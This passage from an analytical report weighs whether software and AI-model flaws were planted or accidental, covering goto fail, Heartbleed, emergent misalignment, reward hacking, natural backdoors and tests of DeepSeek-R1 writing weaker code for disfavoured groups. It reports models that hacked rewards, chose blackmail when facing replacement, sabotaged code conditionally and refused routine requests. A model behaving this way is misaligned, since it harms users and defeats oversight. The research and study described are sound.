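They also apply the framework to eleven real backdoors in routers, cameras, video recorders and a network storage device. All eleven have an explicit step, typically a fixed password or an undocumented command, so none is deniable. The authors say the manufacturers should be held accountable.

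We can learn little from this result about how often planters choose deniable flaws, because people tend to call something a backdoor when they find a secret password in it. An unchecked copy planted in one of the same routers would not have been considered for the table. The authors also complain of a lack of complex real-world samples.

An explicit step also doesn't show a hostile purpose. Wysopal and Eng report in *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* that appliance manufacturers often build in secret access for customer support. One of the eleven cases is a Western Digital storage device that treated visitors as administrators if their own browser supplied a cookie, a small piece of data, identifying them as such. Somebody wrote that check on purpose, but they could have been trying to build a login system without knowing how. The framework would class it as an intentional backdoor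 either way.

### What deniability costs the planter

If bugdoors are so hard to prove, it is natural to wonder why anyone would plant anything else. Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, give part of the answer. They rate weaknesses in encryption on ten properties that a saboteur would value. One is plausible deniability, which they define as the extent to which people could consider a weakness benign or unintentional if it came to light. These are three of their ratings for five historical cases:

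| Weakness | Few people needed | Deniability | Control over who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus Notes export version | Low | Low | High |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Low | Low | High |
| Debian random-number flaw | High | High | Low |
| Heartbleed | High | High | Low |
| Apple's "goto fail" | High | High | Low |

The export version of Lotus Notes, an office program from the 1990s, encrypted part of each key so that the NSA could read that part, and its documentation disclosed this. In the Debian case, a developer removed two lines of code in 2006 because a debugging tool had flagged them. Those lines supplied most of the randomness for encryption keys. Without them, a computer could generate only 32,767 key pairs, and nobody noticed the problem for about two years.

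Across the five cases, the more control a flaw gives over who can exploit it, the less deniable it is. A weakness that only one party can use needs some kind of secret key, and it is hard to give an innocent reason for having one. The authors rate Dual_EC_DRBG low on deniability because nobody could offer a benign reason for knowing its secret number. By contrast, anyone who learned about the Debian flaw could exploit it.

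The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. There are only five cases, and the ratings are subjective, as Schneier and colleagues acknowledge. They see no reason to think the Debian flaw was anything but an honest mistake, and they say much the same of "goto fail". Heartbleed was also widely considered unintentional. They use "saboteur" to name a role, regardless of motive. The three high deniability ratings therefore describe how easily someone could have denied planting these flaws, which were most likely honest mistakes.

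Aitel, writing days after the discovery of the XZ Utils backdoor, reaches a similar conclusion from experience with offensive hacking. Bugdoors are easy to introduce, and Aitel doesn't know of a serious hacking group that hasn't tried them. But outsiders can find them with automated testing tools, and bugdoors are also unreliable. An attack that corrupts a computer's memory sometimes fails, often at the worst moment, and its network traffic may look odd enough for defenders to recognize.

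Intelligence agencies use the term NOBUS ("nobody but us") for a weakness that only they can exploit. Aitel says a bugdoor never qualifies, whereas the XZ backdoor came with a cryptographic lock. An agency that must limit harm to bystanders therefore has a reason to accept a mechanism that looks deliberate. A planter who mainly fears exposure, or who doesn't care who else gets in, has less reason to accept one.

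The lack of a lock restricting who can exploit a flaw is only weak evidence of an accident, because bugdoors, which are flaws planted to look like mistakes, have no lock either. A missing lock should lower the odds of tampering more if a larger share of planters would have wanted one, but nobody has good figures for that share.

### Two bugs that looked suspicious

In February 2014 Apple fixed a flaw in the software its phones and computers used for secure connections. When a device connected to a website, one function checked the site's signature in several steps. An instruction after each step, "goto fail", made the function jump to the end if the step had failed. In one place this instruction appeared twice in a row, and the second copy had no condition. The function always jumped to the end at that point, skipped the remaining check, and reported success. An attacker between the user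 and the website could therefore impersonate the site.

People soon asked whether somebody had done this on purpose. Fortune (2014) listed five theories about the NSA's role, ranging from the agency knowing nothing about the flaw to planting the line with Apple's help. Apple denied the last theory. Gruber (2014) pointed out that the flaw first appeared in iOS 6.0, released in September 2012, and that Apple joined the NSA's PRISM surveillance program that October, according to a leaked agency slide. Gruber said that the timing proved nothing and that the simplest explanation was an engineer's error, perhaps made while merging two versions of a file. That seems right. The timing matters only if joining PRISM was connected to planting flaws, and the slide mentions no such connection.

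Two security experts disagreed about what the line suggested. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University argued in *Goto Fail* (2014) that it was probably an accident, because any programmer who looked at the code would notice two such instructions in a row. Apple also published this file, which made it a poor place to hide a deliberate flaw. Bellovin compared the error to a 1971 paperback novel in which the printer had repeated a paragraph. In *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?* (2014), Schneier called the flaw subtle and hard to spot. He wrote that "this is exactly how I would do it" if he were planting a flaw on purpose, but that he had "no idea" whether this one was deliberate.

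The Register (2014) reported that Adam Langley of Google tried two common compilers with warnings switched on, and neither flagged the line. The line had also survived in Apple's products for well over a year. This shows that people overlooked the flaw, but they often overlook accidental bugs too.

If subtle flaws make up a larger share of planted bugs than of accidental ones, then obvious flaws must make up a smaller share. An accuser can't legitimately treat a subtle flaw as a sign of a skilled planter and an obvious one as a plant made to look accidental, because then every flaw would count as evidence of planting.

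Bellovin did find one feature suspicious. The flaw mattered only for connections that offered forward secrecy, an option that protects past conversations even if someone later steals the website's key. A capable eavesdropper would want to defeat that protection. In *Speculation About Goto Fail* (2014), Bellovin asked what kind of attacker would fit all the facts. He reasoned that a top agency wouldn't risk secret access to Apple's code on something so easy to spot, so the best fit was a moderately capable government with a few targets. He called this reasoning "highly speculative" and still thought the flaw was an accident. An investigator can easily imagine a suspect who would have left exactly the evidence at hand, but doing so doesn't make the suspect more likely to exist.

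Schneier noted that a good audit system at Apple could trace the line to the login that added it and quickly show whether it was an error. Nobody has published evidence of intent. Judging by the next famous bug, even a complete record might not have settled whether the line was deliberate.

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that a large share of the world's web servers used. A new feature let one computer send another a short message and get it back, to confirm that the connection was still alive. The sender stated how long the message was, and OpenSSL didn't check. By overstating the length, an attacker could get back up to 64 kilobytes of other data from the server's memory, including passwords and secret keys.

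In the Heartbleed case, the public knew who had written the code, when, and who had approved it. The programmer had worked on OpenSSL as part of a research project at the University of Münster. In a statement published by Deutsche Telekom, their later employer, the programmer said they had failed to check that the length was realistic, and that the OpenSSL developer who reviewed the change had missed it too. The Los Angeles Times article *German engineer who created 'Heartbleed' bug says it was an accident* (2014) reports that the programmer denied adding the bug on purpose and mentioned having fixed earlier bugs in the same software.

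All of this fits an honest mistake, which is the best-supported explanation. The same evidence would also fit someone who planted the flaw while using a real name, contributing useful work and going through normal review. Jia Tan's contributions to XZ Utils were also mostly useful. In *Heartbleed*, Schneier (2014) wrote, "My guess is accident, but I have no proof." Heartbleed's change history, unlike the Linux log, had no irregularities, which makes planting less likely but doesn't rule it out.

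Bloomberg then reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for years. The agency flatly denied this to Time (2014), and Lawfare printed a similar denial from the Director of National Intelligence. Even if Bloomberg was right, its report was weak evidence about whether the flaw was planted, since spies exploit accidental flaws too.

### Contests for deliberate mistakes

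People who plant flaws rarely confess, so real cases can't show how well reviewers catch flaws designed to fool them. Programming contests provide some evidence because entrants admit planting the flaws. In the Obfuscated V Contest of 2004, programmers wrote vote-counting software that looked correct but miscounted, in some cases only on Election Day. The Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University started the following year, asks for innocent-looking programs that misbehave.

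Entrants in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), wrote software to help inspectors confirm that a warhead was real, with a hidden flaw that let the host country pass off a fake. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, counted more than 40 submissions. According to NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, the judges chose the winner partly for the plausible deniability of its error.

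In The Christian Science Monitor's *How developing and disguising software bugs can help cybersecurity*, Craver estimated that less than half of the entries would fool a real-life inspection, because many are suspiciously long or convoluted for such simple tasks. Craver said the best ones could pass as innocent mistakes. The estimate is one expert's guess, but Craver had read ten years of entries.

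Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, reexamined the 2004 vote-counting programs and found that the malicious lines could be hard to locate even with a hint. For four entries, the organizers' published explanation was wrong or misleading, or the attack it described was missing. Only one is a clear case of the organizers blaming the wrong lines in a program they knew was malicious. Two others had lost the relevant code or command over the years, and in the fourth the organizers had found the right mistake but described it imprecisely.

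Wheeler was fairly optimistic about defenses. Many of the contest entries exploited common programming mistakes, which simple measures such as compiler warnings and automatic reformatting can expose. Entries in a separate cryptography contest were harder to detect, and Wheeler concluded that such code needs specialist reviewers. A winner of that contest, writing for the security company Paragon Initiative Enterprises, agreed, saying that a hurried developer could plausibly have made every choice in the winning entry, but that the company's specialists would have spotted the problem immediately and written a patch.

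That last remark matters because people write patches for ordinary bugs too. A good reviewer can find and fix a deliberate flaw without suspecting anyone. The contests roughly measure whether people notice a flaw. They don't test whether people can tell planted flaws from honest ones, which would require a collection of programs containing both.

They also don't show how often deliberate flaws get through in practice. University of Minnesota researchers submitted intentionally flawed changes to the Linux kernel as an experiment, which led to a public dispute in 2021. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the buggy code reached the main version of the kernel. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes how the Linux Foundation's advisory board established this by reviewing every known change the kernel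 had previously accepted from those researchers. The outcome is reassuring about one small experiment, but the size of the review shows how much work follows when people lose trust in a contributor and can't tell from the code which changes were honest.

### What carries over to language models

Thomas and Francillon did not write about language models, so applying their framework to Heron, the imaginary coding model that writes unsafe pages for the Lowland Relief Fund, is an inference. The framework only partly fits this case.

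The input source could be a user's request or a file that the model reads, and the trigger would be the charity's name. The privileged state is harder to identify. Nobody gains access to anything when Heron writes a bad page, but someone might later if the charity puts the page online. If the purpose was only to make the charity's software worse, there may be no privileged state.

A bigger difficulty is that learned weights contain no readable branch from trigger to payload. The program that runs Heron does much the same arithmetic whatever the request says, and the differences in output come from the weights. The framework's clearest sign of intent is therefore missing, even when everyone agrees that the behavior was deliberate. An analyst with only the weights of the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained would find no line that compares the year with 2024. Under the framework's rules,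 the analyst would have to call the behavior deniable or accidental.

The developer's view also means something different for an AI system. The author of an ordinary program knows at least roughly what branches it has, but Tarn, Heron's developer, lacks that knowledge for most of what Heron does because training produced it. The useful question is whether anyone prepared data, rewards or instructions to produce this behavior. The framework still applies directly to the readable parts of an AI system, such as the system prompt. An instruction there to write weak code for the charity would be as explicit as the password in the router.

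Even without a branch to read, an investigator can examine the form of the trigger and the response. Suppose a meaningless string of twelve characters makes Heron produce the same flawed function every time, while other meaningless strings do nothing. This resembles a hard-coded password, because the string has no meaning that Heron could have generalized from and the fixed response looks like something a person chose.

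The behavior the engineer actually measured, a fourfold rise in dangerous flaws when the request named the charity, resembles a bugdoor. The name has a meaning, and Heron may have learned associations with it from ordinary text. The rise is modest, and Heron makes the same kind of error without the name. Each flawed page, taken alone, could pass for an honest mistake, as "goto fail" could. The pattern is visible only when requests are compared, and the illustrative likelihood ratio for that comparison was just 1.5.

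Aitel's reasoning about control also applies here, though again only by inference. When the request included the charity's name, 140 of the 200 pages were fine. A planter who wanted the donors' details would have to find out which pages were flawed, and anyone else could do the same. This is some evidence against a planter who wanted reliable access, but much weaker evidence against one who only wanted to harm the charity.

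A serious objection to treating an arbitrary trigger as a password is that a model can learn odd associations without anyone planting them, whereas a password comparison is in a program because somebody typed it. The twelve characters might be a serial number that appeared next to that same function on thousands of web pages, and Heron memorized the two together. Researchers have also found natural backdoors, which are trigger-like weaknesses in models that nobody is known to have tampered with.

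How much this weakens the evidence depends on how the investigator found the string. As an invented example, suppose that one meaningless string in a million has such an effect in an untampered model, and that an automated search tries 500,000 of them. The search has about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one. If somebody did plant a string, and the search had a 20 percent chance of including it, the chance of finding at least one string of either kind rises to about 51 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.51 / 0.39, or about 1.3, so the discovery is hardly evidence of planting.

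If the investigator instead tests a single string, copied from a former employee's notebook, the result is much stronger evidence. If a planted string had a 20 percent chance of turning up in such a notebook, the ratio would be 0.2 divided by one in a million, or 200,000. It would be much lower if the string were a product code that was common in the training data and that the employee had an ordinary reason to write down. So even for the trigger that looks most like a password, most of the evidence of intent comes from the notebook and the training data, and very little comes from the model.

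## How can harmful conditional behavior arise without a planter?

The engineer's test result barely changed the odds that someone had planted Heron's flaw, but that conclusion rested on two invented probabilities, 0.9 for a side effect of political training and 0.75 for unplanned generalization. If training almost never had such effects, so that both figures were 0.05, the likelihood ratio would rise from 1.5 to about 14, and the probability of planting from 1.5 percent to about 12 percent. The strength of the test as evidence of planting therefore depends heavily on whether training attaches harmful behavior to a trigger when nobody wants it to.

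Experiments show that it can, but they say much less about how often it happens.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on conversations in which the user asked for ordinary coding help and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated eradicating humanity. This is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow task.

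Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the standard test questions.

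The teaching control is the more informative one because its models learned to write the same code. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference comes from what the code implies about the assistant. A well-meaning assistant might write vulnerable code for a teacher but would not secretly give it to someone who hadn't asked for it.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) explains the effect with a theory called persona selection. During pretraining, a model has to learn many kinds of character to predict text by many kinds of people. Later training selects one of them, normally a helpful and honest assistant. Training on examples of an assistant sabotaging its users favors a different character, who would presumably behave badly in other situations too. The theory is plausible but unsettled. Domingues and colleagues list competing explanations,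 including some based on the training process itself, and note that researchers have tested each on a different mix of models and data.

The effect is also far from universal. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original study found it most strongly in GPT-4o and the open-weight coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently across repeated runs. It also cites a study by Dickson in which the misalignment rate stayed well under 1 percent, though this was still about ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

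Some of the disagreement comes from how misalignment is measured. Researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100, and count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. The measured rate of misalignment can change with the scoring model, the cutoffs and the handful of questions asked. A model that fine-tuning has made less competent can also look malicious.

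Domingues and colleagues tried to fix these problems with a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behavior. They left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data and compared each model with its own earlier version. They used 8 open-weight models and 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which had a control with the same prompts but good answers. The controls produced almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning alone is not the cause. But the team trained each combination only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

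### How a trigger can form by accident

A model that misbehaves everywhere is fairly easy to notice, but the problem Heron's engineer saw depended on one name. The 2025 study included some evidence of conditional behavior. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 percent when the prompts resembled coding tasks, and models trained on another dataset, Evil Numbers, were misaligned only when the prompt contained cues from their training.

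Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies for emergent misalignment can turn it into something much more like a backdoor. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on recipes that were poisonous if the dish included fish and harmless otherwise. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The researchers had made fish the cue for poison, but they had not trained the model to give harmful answers about boredom.

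They also diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, or trained on such conversations afterwards. Both made the models look safe on standard tests:

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | GPT-4o | Resemblance to a coding task | 20% | 65% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, the rest harmless | GPT-4o | Fish or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
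| 20% insecure code, the rest helpful chat | GPT-4o | Request to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Same formatting request | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Mention of preparing class materials | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row complicates the original study because it shows that the teaching control was not entirely clean. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same cue, so the insecure code mattered. But GPT-4o trained on the teaching data reached only 0.3 percent, so the result in the last row may not hold for other models.

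Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also ties some tendencies to particular contexts, and that benign data then weakens the general tendencies more than the context-specific ones. They compare the result to a backdoor that the model has "learned incidentally." In a real company's training data, a few bad examples would normally be mixed with many more good ones, much as in the experiments that diluted the bad data.

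Some accidental triggers are very strange. In a technique called inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that explains the bad behavior, so the model is less likely to generalize from it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant. After this training, telling the model it was "maximally truth-seeking" led to misaligned answers, although the same words didn't do this to the original model. An investigator who found this trigger without seeing the training data might well suspect somebody had chosen it.

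In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described weird generalization, in which narrow and often harmless-looking training data has surprisingly broad effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. The model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for that format, it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

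Dubiński and colleagues used the format to test models trained this way. "Hitler" appeared in 31 percent of replies to a question about the model's name, and 11 percent of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. They then trained new models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In several of these models, an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters was enough to make the "Hitler" replies return.

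The format was visible in the training data, but in the inductive backdoors that the same December work described, neither the trigger nor the harmful response appears in that data.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

Reward hacking is a more ordinary starting point for harmful behavior than the training used in the insecure-code experiments, because a company has little reason to train its product on sabotaged code. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program's tests report success without solving the problem.

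In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs that score well, to train models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. They also gave the models information about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through invented documents. Models that learned to hack then misbehaved on unrelated tests.

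In Anthropic's follow-up, as Dubiński and colleagues report, safety training on chat-like prompts brought misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the original effect remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. The misalignment remained there because the safety training hadn't covered agentic tasks, so a whole type of task acted as the trigger. Developers could easily repeat this mistake without meaning any harm. Inoculation prompting did better in this setting, reducing the misalignment by 75 to 90 percent.

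Outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly because Anthropic's models and training environments are not public. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried a similar procedure at the UK AI Security Institute with four open-weight models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. They left three known flaws in the scoring of coding problems and, for comparison, ran the same training with the flaws fixed.

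When the prompt described the flaws and asked the models not to exploit them, all four still learned to exploit them in most versions of the training. When information about the flaws came only from about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not. Across six tests, the Olmo models' average misalignment rates ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 percent. Most of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, on which one run reached 65 percent.

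That run is weaker evidence than it looks, because its comparison model also drifted toward misalignment. The invented documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking appeared consistently but the resulting misalignment did not. Proof that a company's training rewarded cheating would therefore make emergent misalignment a plausible explanation but would not establish it as the cause.

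### Natural backdoors

In the experiments above, researchers prepared the data or the scoring themselves. For *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues instead downloaded 56 models that others had trained in the usual way, mostly to classify images or text, and searched them for natural backdoors. They counted a weakness as a natural backdoor only if one fixed kind of change to the input made the model misclassify most of the changed examples, while a person would still classify them correctly.

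Researchers found 315 backdoor-like weaknesses in normally trained models, with at least one in every model. In a widely used image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture caused the same wrong label on about 94 percent of 50,000 test images. A comparable patch in a deliberately backdoored model was about five times as large. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the judgment on 90 percent of the test samples. The researchers attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data.

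Chen, Sun and colleagues extended this work to language models for code in *Securing Code Understanding* (June 2026). They define a natural backdoor as a weakness in a benignly trained model that a trigger-like feature can activate, leading to biased or wrong output. They examined 44 combinations of a model, a task and a target output. For each one, an optimization program searched for variable or function names that pushed the model toward the target output. In one example, changing a variable's name from "id" to "jupyter_eid" led the model StarCoder to describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project.

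The team concludes that natural backdoors are prevalent in these models, but the strength of the effect varied widely. The best triggers for hiding or inventing bugs worked on up to 74 percent of samples in one model, whereas some triggers in other tasks worked on only about 1 percent. The larger models StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, which the team tested only on describing code, averaged 5.4 and 7.1 percent. (For code search, the team measured changes in ranking instead.) Whether natural backdoors are common therefore depends heavily on how weak an effect one counts, since a name that changes one output in a hundred is hardly a backdoor in the everyday sense.

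For comparison, Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in three of the models, and these worked almost every time on bug detection. So a highly reliable trigger is some evidence of planting, at least in models like these, but it is not conclusive, because the natural patch that Tao's team found worked about 94 percent of the time.

The evidence on causes is better. In the triggers Chen and colleagues checked, at least one fragment of the name had an unusually strong association with the target output in the training data. Removing that fragment weakened the trigger much more than removing others did. Changing technical settings such as the learning rate made little difference.

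These studies support the earlier point that a long automated search will probably find some odd trigger in an innocent model. They help less with Heron, whose trigger is a meaningful name that ordinary users would type. One trigger from the code study joined five words, one of which never appeared in the dataset for that task. None of the tasks involved writing less secure code for a particular group.

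### Accidental triggers in released models

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied cases closer to an ordinary user's experience. They searched released models for normal behavior that appeared in the wrong context. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because the request mentioned invoices and vouchers. The search was designed to find failures, so its success rates don't measure how often users would encounter them.

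The training data for those models is not public, so the team looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is. Tülu 3 sometimes writes code that nobody asked for when a question uses very formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85 percent of these uses are in a single coding dataset.

In the most complete case, Murray and colleagues traced an unwanted conditional behavior in Tülu 3 to particular training data. About 250 examples taught the model to reject false claims, such as the premise of a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to deny the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. This mistake became less common when they trained new models with fewer of the rejections, or with added examples of true inventions.

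This is the best evidence here that a released model can acquire a trigger by accident, although a wrong answer about lightning rods is very different from sabotage. Another case looks a little more like Heron's problem, because an irrelevant feature of the request made the model's work worse. Adding mathematical typesetting commands to a question, without changing its meaning, made Tülu 3 less accurate and more likely to invent results from software it could not run. The likely source was again one dataset.

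### Implanted behavior and behavior without an implanter

In simplified notation, Matsuoka describes a latent backdoor as a rule with two cases:

P(a | x) = P_harmful(a | x) if T(x) = 1

P(a | x) = P_benign(a | x) if T(x) = 0

Here x is everything the system receives, a is its output or action, and T is 1 when the trigger is present. The formula fits a planted backdoor and the fish-recipe model equally well because it describes what the system does, not how it came to do it.

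Matsuoka uses "backdoor" only for cases where somebody implanted the link between trigger and harm, deliberately or by accident. A model can also behave harmfully under certain conditions without anyone implanting that link, for example when its goals conflict or it faces replacement. In one set of controlled scenarios, Anthropic found that models from several developers sometimes chose blackmail or leaked information when harmful action was the only apparent way to reach a goal, but almost never did so without the conflict.

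Investigators have reason to trace a model's history and try to reconstruct the trigger if someone implanted the link between the trigger and the harmful behavior, but if nobody did, there may be no suspicious file or unauthorized change to find.

Matsuoka's distinction, however, groups accidental implants with deliberate ones, so it doesn't separate planted behavior from emergent behavior. Tülu 3's mistake about inventions came from about 250 examples that a search of the training data could find, but nobody planted the mistake. Finding the data responsible for a behavior therefore doesn't show that anyone intended it.

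### Possible is not the same as likely

Most of these experiments used data that researchers had chosen because they expected or hoped to see an effect. The results show that unintended generalization is possible, but not how often it happens in commercial training or whether it explains a particular released model's behavior. The security company CrowdStrike suggested emergent misalignment as an explanation for DeepSeek-R1's weaker code, but that hypothesis would need evidence from the model's own training. Murray's team could test such a hypothesis for Tülu 3 because the data was public, but outsiders can't do this for most open-weight models.

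An engineer could test emergent misalignment as an explanation even without the data. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the trigger brought out bad behavior on many subjects. If something similar had happened to Heron, mentioning the Lowland Relief Fund should also produce some hostile or dangerous answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. If only the code got worse, emergent misalignment would be a poorer explanation, but a narrow learned association like Tülu 3's or a narrow backdoor would still be a good one.

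Strong evidence for an emergent mechanism would still not rule out intent. In the laboratory, researchers chose the data that produced the emergent behavior. A model learns from bad examples in the same way whether they entered the training set by accident or through data poisoning by an outsider. Someone who had read this research could also choose training data for its likely side effects.

Suppose researchers proved that Heron's flaw arose through generalization. If 90 percent of innocent cases would show this mechanism and 30 percent of planters would rely on it, the likelihood ratio would be 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. The odds of planting would fall from 1:66 to 1:198. Both percentages are invented, and the second would rise if more planters learned to use the method. If it reached 90 percent, proof of generalization would no longer change the odds.

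## Do some models write weaker code for disfavored users?

Heron is invented, but three companies have reported a similar problem in real models. CrowdStrike, a US security company, tested DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. In 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American one. Hirundo, a company that removes unwanted behavior from AI models, tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder the same year. All three reported that the code became less secure when the prompt named certain customers. The evidence for such an effect is fairly good for Qwen3-Coder and weaker for DeepSeek-R1. None of the companies has shown that anyone intended it.

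### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

For CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 20, 2025), researchers ran the full downloaded model themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have affected the answers. They wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code and usually specified who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of this prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

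A second language model then graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, one person graded 85 randomly selected answers on the same scale. The judge was right 91 percent of the time about whether code was vulnerable.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when no customer was named, and in 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent of the baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent. The company also says that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code, but it gives a rate only for Tibet.

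The published examples are more dramatic than the averages. When asked for code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote passwords directly into the program and produced invalid PHP, yet described the result as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike combined several triggers in a request for a Uyghur community website, and the model built a working site whose administration panel was open to anyone. Repeated attempts at this request always had severe flaws, while sites for a football fan club had milder ones. But CrowdStrike chose these examples because they were striking, and it doesn't report how many sites of each kind it generated.

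DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, whereas Western models almost always agreed. Its written reasoning sometimes included a remark that the group was sensitive and a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. This is the clearest conditional behavior in the study, because anyone can recognize a refusal and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike a hidden flaw, however, a refusal is visible to the user.

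CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to assess why the code varied. It thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggested that this might instead be emergent misalignment, in which political training had taught the model to associate these groups with something bad. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, presented the study as evidence of a growing threat of foreign influence and cyber espionage. Espionage implies that the code was weakened on purpose, which CrowdStrike had not claimed.

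The press had reported different figures two months earlier. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, which drew on a Washington Post story, gives 23 percent for standard requests and more than 42 percent for projects associated with the Islamic State, and says the model refused 61 percent of Islamic State requests. CrowdStrike's November report lists the Islamic State among the wordings tested but gives no rate for it, and doesn't explain why the baseline changed.

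### How much weight the Tibet figure can bear

CrowdStrike did not publish the number of graded answers behind each percentage, so the following calculation is illustrative. Assume that both wordings had 250 independent runs, one for each of the 50 tasks repeated five times. The usual test for a difference between two proportions is

z = (p₁ − p₀) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)]

where p₁ and p₀ are the two rates, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of runs, and p is the rate for both groups combined. Here,

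z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √[0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)] ≈ 2.2

which gives a p-value of about 0.03. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 3 percent of the time.

That would be respectable evidence if Tibet had been the only comparison. But 121 versions allow 120 comparisons with the baseline, and we'd expect 3 or 4 of them to have a p-value this low even if none of the wordings mattered. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 120, to about 0.0004. The Tibet rate would have had to be about 33 percent to meet that threshold. This correction is strict, and a researcher who had named Tibet in advance could use a less strict one, but CrowdStrike presents the figure as an example from a large set of results.

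The 250 runs are not independent either. Five answers to the same task tend to share flaws, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula implies. But both wordings used the same 50 tasks, and comparing them task by task would remove much of the variation. Without the individual results, nobody can tell which effect is bigger.

More basically, the Tibet prompt adds both Tibet and an industrial control system to the baseline. A fair comparison would be with a prompt that mentions a control system but no location. CrowdStrike's design appears to include such a prompt, but the report doesn't give its rate. The September figure of 23 percent may be that rate, since Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* discusses industrial control systems as one of the main findings. If so, Tibet itself added about 4 points, not 8, and the p-value with 250 runs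 per prompt would be about 0.26.

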